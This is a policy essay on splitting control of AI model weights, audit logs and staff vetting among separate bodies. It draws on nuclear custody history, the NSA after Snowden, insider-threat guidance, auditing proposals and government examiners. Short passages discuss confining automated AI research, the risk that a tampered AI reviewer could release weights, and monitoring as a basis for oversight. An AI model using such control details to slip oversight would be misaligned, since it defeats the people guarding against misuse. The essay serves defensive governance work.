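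Rewards make silence more expensive to buy as the number of people needed for misuse grows. If misuse takes five people and each could claim $10 million for reporting it, a leader would have to spend over $50 million to make silence worth more to all five. If misuse takes two, the cost is a little over $20 million. However, the developer would have to deal with a stream of mistaken or malicious reports, some of them about colleagues who merely disagree with management. The reward would also have to come from a fund that the accused could not block. The Air Force used punishment as well, and the 79 officers it disciplined included some who had only known about the cheating and failed to report it, according to Jacobson (2014), in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*.

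**Separate funding** stops a developer from threatening a body's income over a finding the developer dislikes. It costs more than letting the developer shop around. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly double the old price, largely because the old price was too low to pay for honest measurements. At an AI developer, most of the money would go on skilled staff and secure rooms, which would cost little compared with training a leading model.

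Deciding who controls the fund is harder. If one official can cut the budgets of the custodian, the log holder and the vetting body, separate funding recreates the shared control that mattered most in the opening calculation. Developers could instead pay a levy set by a published formula, with each body's budget fixed for several years, but this would also protect the income of a lazy or incompetent body during that time.

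## What does the division cost in speed and coordination?

Dividing control of the weights, the logs and vetting has four drawbacks. Staff have to wait for approvals. Bodies that disagree can block each other indefinitely. A warning sign that one body notices may never reach the body that could act on it. And each body may assume that a job is another's responsibility.

### Waiting for approvals

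Suppose a request needs an answer from three bodies, and each answers within an hour 95% of the time. If their delays are independent, all three answer within the hour 85.7% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about 14 requests in 100 would be late, compared with five if a single body decided. Internal audit, which Schuett thought could hold up a release by weeks, could add to the delay.

If any two of the three answers were enough, 99.3% of requests would get them within the hour. This rule works when the approvals are interchangeable, for example when three custodians all make the same check, but not when the bodies have different functions. If the vetting body fails to answer, neither of the others can check whether the person asking is still trusted. If the log holder fails to answer, the action may go unrecorded. The rule would also let two corrupt bodies do what would otherwise take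 three.

A developer can get the same speed by putting more people on duty in each body. If each body has two officers, each available within the hour 95% of the time, and either can answer for the body, all three bodies answer in time 99.3% of the time. However, one officer could then approve a request alone. If each body instead has three officers on duty and needs two of them to agree, all three bodies answer in time 97.8% of the time. This requires nine officers on duty at once, and covering one post day and night takes about five people, so the three bodies would need about 45 people in total.

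These figures are too optimistic if one event, such as a public holiday or a network failure, delays everyone at once.

Much of the work can happen before anyone makes a request. The vetting body can keep a list of eligible people for software to check instantly, and an outside log can issue receipts automatically, so only the custodian's officers would have to answer in person. When several people have to answer, they should all receive the request at the same time, because three bodies that take 40 minutes each will take two hours if each waits for the one before.

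### Deadlock

Two bodies that disagree may never reach a decision, so the rules have to specify what happens in the meantime. The weights should not be exported until both bodies agree, because waiting a week does less harm than an irreversible loss. Either body should be able to stop a model or suspend an account on its own.

The power to stop things is also open to abuse. For example, a custodian could shut down the company's service to win a dispute over its budget. To limit this, a stop could lapse after a day or two unless another body confirmed it, as with the suspensions of keyholders described earlier.

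Some disputes will still need a tie-breaker. In the American government, the president can settle a quarrel between two agencies because both answer to him. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is the chief executive, who cannot fairly decide a dispute about their own request. The company would have to name someone else in advance and set a deadline for the decision.

### The case for a single security office

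The strongest argument for keeping the powers together is that the warning signs of a theft are often scattered. An engineer who plans to steal the weights might download unusual files, take an undeclared trip abroad and quarrel with a manager. If the powers are divided, the log holder would see the downloads, the vetting body might learn of the trip, and human resources would hear about the quarrel.

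Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a thief who shows all three signs. Each sign also appears, independently, in 5% of the innocent employees. Each department would have about 50 innocent people on its list and no reason to pick out the thief. An office that combined the lists would probably find only the thief's name on all three, because the chance that at least one innocent employee shows every sign is only 12%.

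NIST calls for insider-threat programmes to bring technical and nontechnical information together for central analysis, with one senior official responsible for the programme. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) for federal agencies likewise begins with the appointment of a senior official and has a chapter on integrating and analysing information.

A single office can also act faster. NIST's catalogue includes a control for disabling the accounts of high-risk people within a set time, and it describes close coordination among system administrators, lawyers, human resources managers and authorizing officials as essential. One security chief could order the accounts disabled within minutes, while three separate bodies might need longer than that just to arrange a call. If the response failed, it would also be clear who was responsible.

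But NIST argues for central analysis, which analysts can do without holding the keys to the weights or choosing the keyholders. A developer could set up a small matching team and have each department send it only a code for each person on its list. The team would ask to see someone's records only if the same code appeared on at least two lists. In the example, it would open the files of the thief and about seven innocent people, out of about 143 people on at least one list.

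Limited sharing would lose some of the benefit, because the codes can only convey signs that somebody has defined beforehand. An investigator who read everything might notice other patterns, such as an engineer's downloads always coming just before a trip. Management could also get a critic onto a list by starting a quarrel, so a match should require at least one sign that management cannot produce. The matching team should refer cases to others instead of suspending people itself. With these limits, a developer could probably keep most of the protection that full sharing gives against spies without giving one office all three powers.

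### How the US military gained custody of nuclear weapons

In 1946 Congress gave custody of American nuclear weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, while the armed forces planned how to use them. Only the president could transfer weapons between the two. The division lasted little more than a decade, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

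The armed forces objected early on, arguing in a 1948 memorandum that where "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", people may fail to act because they are confused about who must do what. The commission's experts replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. President Truman sided with the commission that summer.

The early bombs were easy to divide because the nuclear capsule was separate from the rest of the weapon. In 1950 Truman let the military keep bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the commission kept the capsules in the United States. Neither part worked without the other. But the capsules would have had to be flown out before an attack. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman approved the first transfer of capsules to the military. He had decided this before he spoke to the commission's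 chairman.

A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in authorizing the release of the commission's remaining weapons and in notifying the people involved. The following April, President Eisenhower agreed that every finished weapon would be transferred automatically if a senior commander declared a defence emergency.

Eisenhower had meanwhile left the most powerful bombs in the commission's custody, even at military bases. Nobody could insert a capsule into one unless a commission custodian approved and was present. The custodians communicated with the commission largely over the military's network. Military leaders complained that the arrangement made their forces less ready, and the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote that it served no real purpose. In November 1956 Eisenhower made the military responsible for the security and safety of all weapons at these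 bases, although the commission kept custody of the most powerful ones. From February 1957, military officers acted as the commission's custodians there. The commission then had custody in little more than name, because its custodians belonged to the organisation they were supposed to check.

Eisenhower ended even this arrangement in 1959. By 1961 the commission controlled less than 10% of the stockpile, according to a paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

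In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) writes that custody of US nuclear weapons passed from civilians to the military in many small steps, as the Cold War made speed seem more important and later commissioners fought less hard to keep custody. New designs also sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, which made separate custody harder. Wellerstein doubts that technology forced the outcome, because designers could have kept the parts separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

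Separate custody of model weights could erode in the same way. Each exception might seem reasonable at the time, such as an export during an outage, a custodian borrowed from the company's staff, or a new key service with only one master key. Every exception should therefore have an end date, and any permanent change should need the consent of the body that would lose power.

The military had a better argument for speed than an AI developer usually has. Its commanders feared that a delay during a surprise attack might leave them unable to respond, whereas a developer that waits a day to export its weights is normally just set back by that day.

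### Two-person control at the NSA

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems. After the leaks became public in June 2013, the NSA announced two-person controls, which became part of a programme of 40 security measures. In *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of these measures, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms.

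Three years after the leaks, the NSA had only partly put the two-person rule in place. The auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of the four sites they visited, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Unlocked racks make two-person access much weaker, because one person can get at the equipment when the other briefly looks away.

The NSA had also planned to reduce the number of people with privileged access to its systems. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had cut the number of system administrators. But the inspector general found that the total number of privileged users rose steadily after the agency made people reapply for access. The agency could not prove how many there had been before, because it no longer had the spreadsheet in which staff had kept the count.

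In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The auditors found that it had counted some partly finished work as complete and had no overall plan for judging progress. Its managers replied that they had needed to act urgently and to balance security against missions that changed daily. That is a fair explanation for the first few months, but less so for racks still unlocked three years later. An AI developer that introduced two-person control in a hurry after a theft could easily make the same mistakes, so it should budget for the routine work of managing keys, updating lists and checking rooms.

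The audit tested whether the controls were in place but did not measure how long staff waited for a second person. The account of the 1955 nuclear alert does not give the length of the delays either. An AI developer could measure its own delays by running its approval system for a month without letting it block anything, and recording when each request arrived and when each approver answered. The longest waits would matter more than the average, because they tempt people to bypass the rules.

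### Which actions can wait for people

Delays set work back further as AI does more of it. Davidson and colleagues expect that future AI systems could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. At those speeds, a system that waited an hour with nothing else to do would lose the equivalent of 30 hours to 15 days of human thinking.

Developers are already planning for automated research. Anthropic made an announcement in November about its own threshold, and a primary use case for the draft SL5 standard is a company close to fully automating AI research.

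People could not approve every step of this work. If AI agents ran 10,000 experiments a day and each experiment needed five-minute reviews from two people, the company would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. Many of them would probably start approving requests without reading them.

To address this, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets AI models write and run experiments without the full human review if the experiments take place in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights. An AI system can therefore try thousands of ideas without waiting for a person, but it still cannot run an untested program inside an enclave.

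The same approach can be used to divide control. People should approve actions that are rare or hard to undo, while software handles the frequent and reversible ones:

| Action | Who approves it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting the weights | Every responsible body, each time | The export waits |
| Installing new software in an enclave | Two bodies, once for each version | The old version keeps running |
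| Using an unguarded model for tests | Two bodies, once for each project, with an end date | The project waits |
| Running a confined experiment or restarting a server | Software that checks the rules and logs the action | The action goes ahead if it passes |
| Stopping a model or suspending an account | Any one body | The stop takes effect at once |

Fine-tuning is again the hardest case because it can weaken the guardrails. A developer could let approved training programs run without waiting for a person's approval, but keep each new model in a confined test environment until someone approves wider use. Researchers would then wait only for the few models they wanted to use elsewhere. Someone could still misuse a model inside the test environment, so the outside log would have to cover activity there too.

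AI reviewers could shorten the remaining waits by checking requests and preparing summaries for the human approvers. Developers could safely let them refuse a request or pass it to a person. Letting them approve an export alone would be riskier, because a reviewer that had been tampered with could release the weights before anyone noticed.

### Emergency access

Some problems must be dealt with before everyone can approve the response. NIST allows for emergency accounts that bypass the normal authorization process, and for an audited override of access controls when there is a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical work. Each organisation decides who may use the override and under what conditions.

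An AI developer would need emergency access less often than it might expect. If a fire threatened a data centre, staff could move an encrypted copy of the weights without unlocking it. If a model was behaving dangerously, any one body could stop it. The most likely reasons for emergency access are an urgent security fix at night, or a failure at the outside custodian that prevents the company's servers from restarting. Emergency access should therefore let staff install a fix or restart an approved model, but never let them export readable weights or turn off the log.

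The company could let a few named duty officers use these limited functions and require two of them to act together. The chief executive and the security chief should not be among them, because those two have the most power over the other staff. In advance, the outside custodian could give the officers a sealed code that unlocks only these functions, so they could still act if nobody at the custodian answered.

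The US government adopted a similar method for nuclear weapons in 1960, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). Until then, a single commander could trigger an automatic transfer of weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military. The new procedure required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority. The commission and the military agreed on a secret code word, which the commission gave to its custodians and the military gave to the people who could issue the order. A custodian could then check that an order was genuine without first reaching the commission.

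The key service should alert the outside log holder, the vetting body and a board member as soon as someone uses the code, and the officers should have no way to delay the alert. The 1960 procedure similarly required the military to report a transfer order immediately to the president and the commission's chairman. The service should also record the whole session.

NIST recommends that emergency accounts shut down automatically after a set period, rather than stay open until an administrator closes them. A developer might set the period at four hours and require another body's consent to extend it. NIST exempts accounts of last resort, which staff use when the network is down, from automatic expiry. A developer that needed such an account could have another body keep the password sealed and change it after every use.

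Within a few days of any emergency access, a reviewer from a body that did not use it should decide whether the emergency was real and check every action in the session against the stated reason. If there was no emergency, the reviewer should treat the case as possible misuse. If real emergencies happen every month, the normal approvals are probably too slow, and the company should speed them up before staff come to depend on emergency access.

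The bodies should also rehearse the procedure without warning, including at night and with one of them out of contact. A rehearsal would test whether the code works, the alarm reaches the right people and access ends after four hours.

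## Which bodies could hold each power, and who would hold them to account?

An AI developer has four main ways to assign control of model weights, audit logs and personnel vetting. It could give each to a department under the chief executive, make those departments report to separate committees of the board, hire outside firms, or combine its own staff with outside firms and government examiners. The last option would protect against the widest range of people, but it would cost the most, and no developer appears to have tried it.

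### Four arrangements

Developers now have something close to three departments under one chief executive. The main change would be to take the logs and vetting away from the security chief, so that three managers of equal rank run the departments.

If board committees oversaw the departments, the custodian might report to a security committee, the log department to the audit committee, and the vetting department to a committee on senior appointments. Each committee would choose its department's head, whom the chief executive could not dismiss.

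If the powers went to outside firms, the cloud provider that hosts the model could hold the key, another firm could store the log, and a screening firm could decide who is eligible for access. An auditor would check their work.

In the mixed arrangement, the company and an outside custodian would each hold a necessary part of the key, and an outside body would keep the log. A vetting panel would use government background checks to decide who may be a keyholder. Government examiners would work inside the company and could inspect everything, but would hold no part of the key and could not remove a keyholder.

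| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments under the chief executive | The chief executive | The company, through budgets the chief executive sets | The chief executive | The chief executive |
| Board committees | A different committee for each department | The company, through budgets the board sets | The same committees | The full board |
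| Outside firms | The company, by signing contracts | The company, through fees | The company, by ending contracts | An arbitrator or a court |
| Mixed | The board for the outside custodian, an accrediting body for the log holder, a trust for the vetting panel, a government agency for the examiners | An industry levy, with taxes paying for the examiners | Each appointer, for stated causes only | A referee named in advance, then a court |

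In the mixed arrangement, several parties make the appointments because a single one could fill every body with people loyal to it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint the vetting panel, but it also chooses some of the directors, so it would not be fully independent of the board. This overlap is tolerable because secret misuse would still need the help of the log holder, which neither the trust nor the board appoints.

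### Whom each arrangement would stop

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tested these arrangements side by side. They assume that each body requires two of its own staff to approve sensitive actions.

| Arrangement | Rogue employee | Chief executive | Security chief | Government seeking control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments under the chief executive | Good | Almost none | Good, if the three managers are equals | Poor, with one person to coerce |
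| Board committees | Good | Fair, while directors stay independent and informed | Good | Poor, with one board to coerce |
| Outside firms | Good, but with new insiders | Fair, until the company ends the contracts | Good | Fair, though many firms need the government's goodwill |
| Mixed | Good, but with new insiders | Good | Good | Fair, if officials hold no keys |

A developer worried only about its security chief can solve most of the problem with a reorganisation, which costs very little. Restraining the chief executive is much harder, because a chief executive can undo the reorganisation.

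None of the four arrangements can stop a government from taking control of the weights by passing a law or sending in soldiers. At most, a developer can hope to make the government act openly. Officials who wanted to use a model secretly would need to coerce one person in the simplest arrangement, but in the mixed one they would need the company and the outside custodian to cooperate and the log holder to keep quiet.

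### Boards depend on what staff tell them

Board committees can restrain a chief executive only if the directors can keep their seats when they oppose the executive. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) argues that independence at the top of a company is not enough. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group, whose members rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal. The board was meant to oversee the chief executive, but it relied on this group of his appointees to learn about dangers.

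Caputo proposes treating such teams like the Federal Reserve and other independent US agencies. The board would have to ratify appointments, members would have protection from removal, and a fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. He accepts that this would slow decisions and take resources from other work, and he thinks outside regulation would still be needed.

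*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) makes a similar proposal for models that a company uses only internally. Access to the models would depend on need and potentially on a security clearance. An oversight board would supervise decisions about internal use, and a separate team would enforce the rules by monitoring what staff do with the models. This would separate decisions from enforcement, but the company would have to set up both bodies itself.

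Shareholders can also take control of the committees by replacing the board members who sit on them. Mark Zuckerberg could do this at Meta because he controls a majority of the votes.

### Outside firms have their own interests

A cloud provider is an obvious custodian because it already runs the machines. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so these hosts could lose money by stopping a model. They also develop AI models, which gives a developer good reason not to let them read its logs. A cloud provider could hold part of the key, and a firm with no AI business could store the log.

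If the developer can cancel an outside firm's contract at will, it has almost as much control over the firm as over one of its own departments. The contracts should therefore run for several years and end early only for stated causes. If the developer wants to end one, the firm should be able to tell the board and any regulator why.

Vetting is probably the least suitable of the three powers for a commercial supplier to hold. Screening firms can check a candidate's debts and criminal record, but the hardest vetting decisions require judging people's loyalties. A firm that wants to renew its contract will also be reluctant to reject a candidate whom the chief executive likes.

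### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that private auditors should use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models that only employees use, information security and how leaders make safety decisions. That scope could easily include who controls the weights, logs and vetting.

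Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend level 2, which involves more confidential information and a broader look at the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

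This is a serious limitation, because a chief executive with a secret project would deceive the auditors. An outside log holder would help the auditors, who could compare what executives told them with records the company could not change.

Developers usually grant confidential access through individually negotiated contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment, in which pollution auditors became more truthful when plants no longer chose or paid them, supports this part of the proposal.

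Audit findings would lapse when their stated conditions no longer held. For example, a finding that two bodies control the key would lapse if the company opened a data centre with its own key service. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public could receive a shortened version.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The SEC appoints the board's members, and board chairs left in 2021 and 2025, each within months of a change of party at the SEC. An AI accreditation body could face the same political pressure, so it should not control the appointment of both custodians and log holders.

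Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would probably gain work if companies or governments adopted the proposal, which is a reason to examine its details carefully, but they also know more than most about how developers limit access.

### What METR could see and publish

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence so far of what an outside evaluator can learn from a developer's internal data. The work examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it did not test the control of weights or logs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on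 benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

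METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

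In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. It is unclear whether the review influenced the announcement.

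Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and tell readers whether its findings depended on that material.

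Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, probably because its reviewers had seen far less than the November team of what a competitor would want. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

Evidence from an audit of keys and logs would be less useful to competitors but more useful to thieves, so a developer would probably want to redact it too. One solution is to show the full evidence to a regulator or a second evaluator, who could publicly confirm that it supports the audit's conclusions.

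In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that METR worked there at the company's invitation. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to return, and might soften a report to get it.

Secrets can also leak from evaluators. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), one evaluator's account of its own rules, describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An outside body that holds audit logs would need rules at least this strict.

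### Government examiners inside companies

Government examiners with legal powers could inspect a developer without its invitation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would not override stronger state laws. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

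*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short anonymous policy document from November, also proposes that federal examiners work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. Government agencies would agree within six months on a scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

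The examiners would follow the example of federal supervision of large banks and nuclear power stations. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was being built instead of waiting for an incident. They would test whether the safeguards matched the model's danger and protected it from theft and misuse. Their work would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

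An examiner on the premises could, for example, attend a key ceremony without warning or ask an engineer to explain a session in the outside log, which an auditor visiting once a year could not do. But the document leaves open who would appoint the examiners, how long they would stay at one company and how a company could challenge their findings.

Experience with bank examiners suggests that working inside a company can weaken an examiner's independence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff were too deferential to banks and afraid to speak up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to keep its resident inspectors independent by normally limiting them to seven years at one power station. AI examiners should probably move sooner, although each would take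 knowledge of one developer's secrets to the next site.

The British government's AI Security Institute has three years' experience of testing leading models. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to develop good practice with companies without seeking to impose requirements. Companies may be more open with people who cannot punish them, but this approach would not compel an unwilling chief executive to hand over audit logs.

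Examiners in the United States would also struggle to stay independent of the president. Caputo notes that the law has been moving against independent agencies at least since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, the 2020 case in which the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the head of a consumer finance agency at will. A president who could replace the examiners' boss could direct their work. The mixed arrangement therefore lets examiners inspect but gives them no keys.

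### The secret US review of models

The US government already reviews models before release under unpublished rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House then decided not to publish the framework.

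De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments have good reason to review models with advanced hacking abilities. She objects that nobody outside the process can tell which models it covers, how long a review can last or how to contest a decision. In the weeks after the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days. OpenAI also had to limit access to its GPT-5.6 model for two weeks. Roughly 100 organisations had approved access, on criteria that the government has not published.

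De Mooy points out that export rules have long been predictable even though parts of the process are secret. The government publishes the encryption strength or processor speed that triggers a review, but classifies how it assesses each case. She suggests doing the same for AI, with written reasons for each decision, an appeal to a different authority, and yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews. If the government missed its deadline for a review, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

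That default is sensible for a product launch, because otherwise officials could block a product by doing nothing, but it would be dangerous for an export of readable weights, because nobody can reverse the export.

The 19-day shutdown also shows that the government can stop a model without a key. Giving it one would mainly let it help unlock and use the model, which is the power most worth withholding from a government that might seek control.

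### Can the security bodies become too powerful?

A custodian that the chief executive cannot dismiss might also escape everyone else's control. It could delay requests until the company agreed to a larger budget, or favour one developer over another. A log holder could build files on researchers, and a vetting panel could end the career of anyone it disliked. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years and collected damaging information about politicians, which made presidents reluctant to remove him.

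This objection is strong against a single security authority with all three powers but weaker against three separate bodies, because a custodian that cannot edit the log leaves evidence of its own abuses. Each body could still do harm alone, and several remedies address different parts of that problem.

**Narrow mandates** limit what a body may do. A log holder could have authority to store records, report suspicious ones and temporarily suspend an account, but not to judge whether a product is wise. Borderline cases, such as whether a researcher's complaint about safety is a security matter, are hard to decide. A body that interprets its own mandate will tend to enlarge it, so someone else should settle these cases. Even then, a narrow mandate may leave no one responsible for some dangerous activities.

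**Fixed terms** prevent anyone from staying as long as Hoover. In 1976 Congress limited FBI directors to ten years, but presidents have dismissed directors before their terms ended, so terms also need protection against early removal. Long, staggered terms make it harder for one appointer to replace a whole board. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so if everyone served in full, a president would fill only two seats in four years. With staggered two-year terms, a new appointer could replace all seven members within two years. However, long terms also protect a member who is lazy or captured.

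**Published counts of overrides** show how often leaders reject a body's advice. In *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a former Google DeepMind employee proposes a seven-member company body to review government contracts involving the use of force or surveillance. Members would serve two-year terms, and only the chief scientist could remove them early, with a written explanation to the whole body. Each review could last at most 20 working days. The body could not block a contract, but a yearly report to all AI employees would include the number of times leaders had overruled it. Leaders would have to give 30 days' notice and disclose the body's unresolved findings before changing or dissolving it.

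Under the scheme, the body would only advise, except that nobody could remove the systems that monitor how customers use the models without its approval, because the rest of the oversight depends on those systems. For the same reason, a developer should not be able to narrow what it logs without the log holder's consent, though most of the log holder's work can be advisory.

Counts of overrides take little effort to publish and reveal few secrets, but they are easy to misread. If leaders overruled a body twice last year, they may have accepted 98 of its 100 objections, or the body may have objected only twice because it was afraid. The report should therefore include the number of objections as well as the number of overrides. It should also count the times the body blocked a request and a later reviewer found the block unjustified, so that the body faces pressure as well as the company.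 Even then, a single override could matter more than 50 others, and a chief executive who did not care about embarrassment could ignore the figures.

**Courts** can order a body to follow its rules and can compensate people it has wronged. They work best when the body must give written reasons, which a judge can compare with the evidence. But American courts defer heavily to the government on security judgements, as the clearance cases showed, and a ruling can take months. Courts also need someone to bring a case, which a researcher who loses access can do, but the public cannot sue over misuse that a captured log holder has hidden.

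**Legislative oversight** can begin without a lawsuit. A legislature can set a body's powers by law, question its leaders, demand records and hear secret evidence in closed session. Under De Mooy's proposal, a reviewing authority that fails to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures its powers would expire unless Congress renewed them.

Few legislators have the time or expertise to examine key services and log settings, and a governing party may not want to embarrass its own president. Expiry dates can also backfire. If an outside custodian's powers lapsed every five years unless Congress voted to renew them, a captured custodian could not last indefinitely, but a developer could get rid of an honest one by persuading Congress to do nothing.
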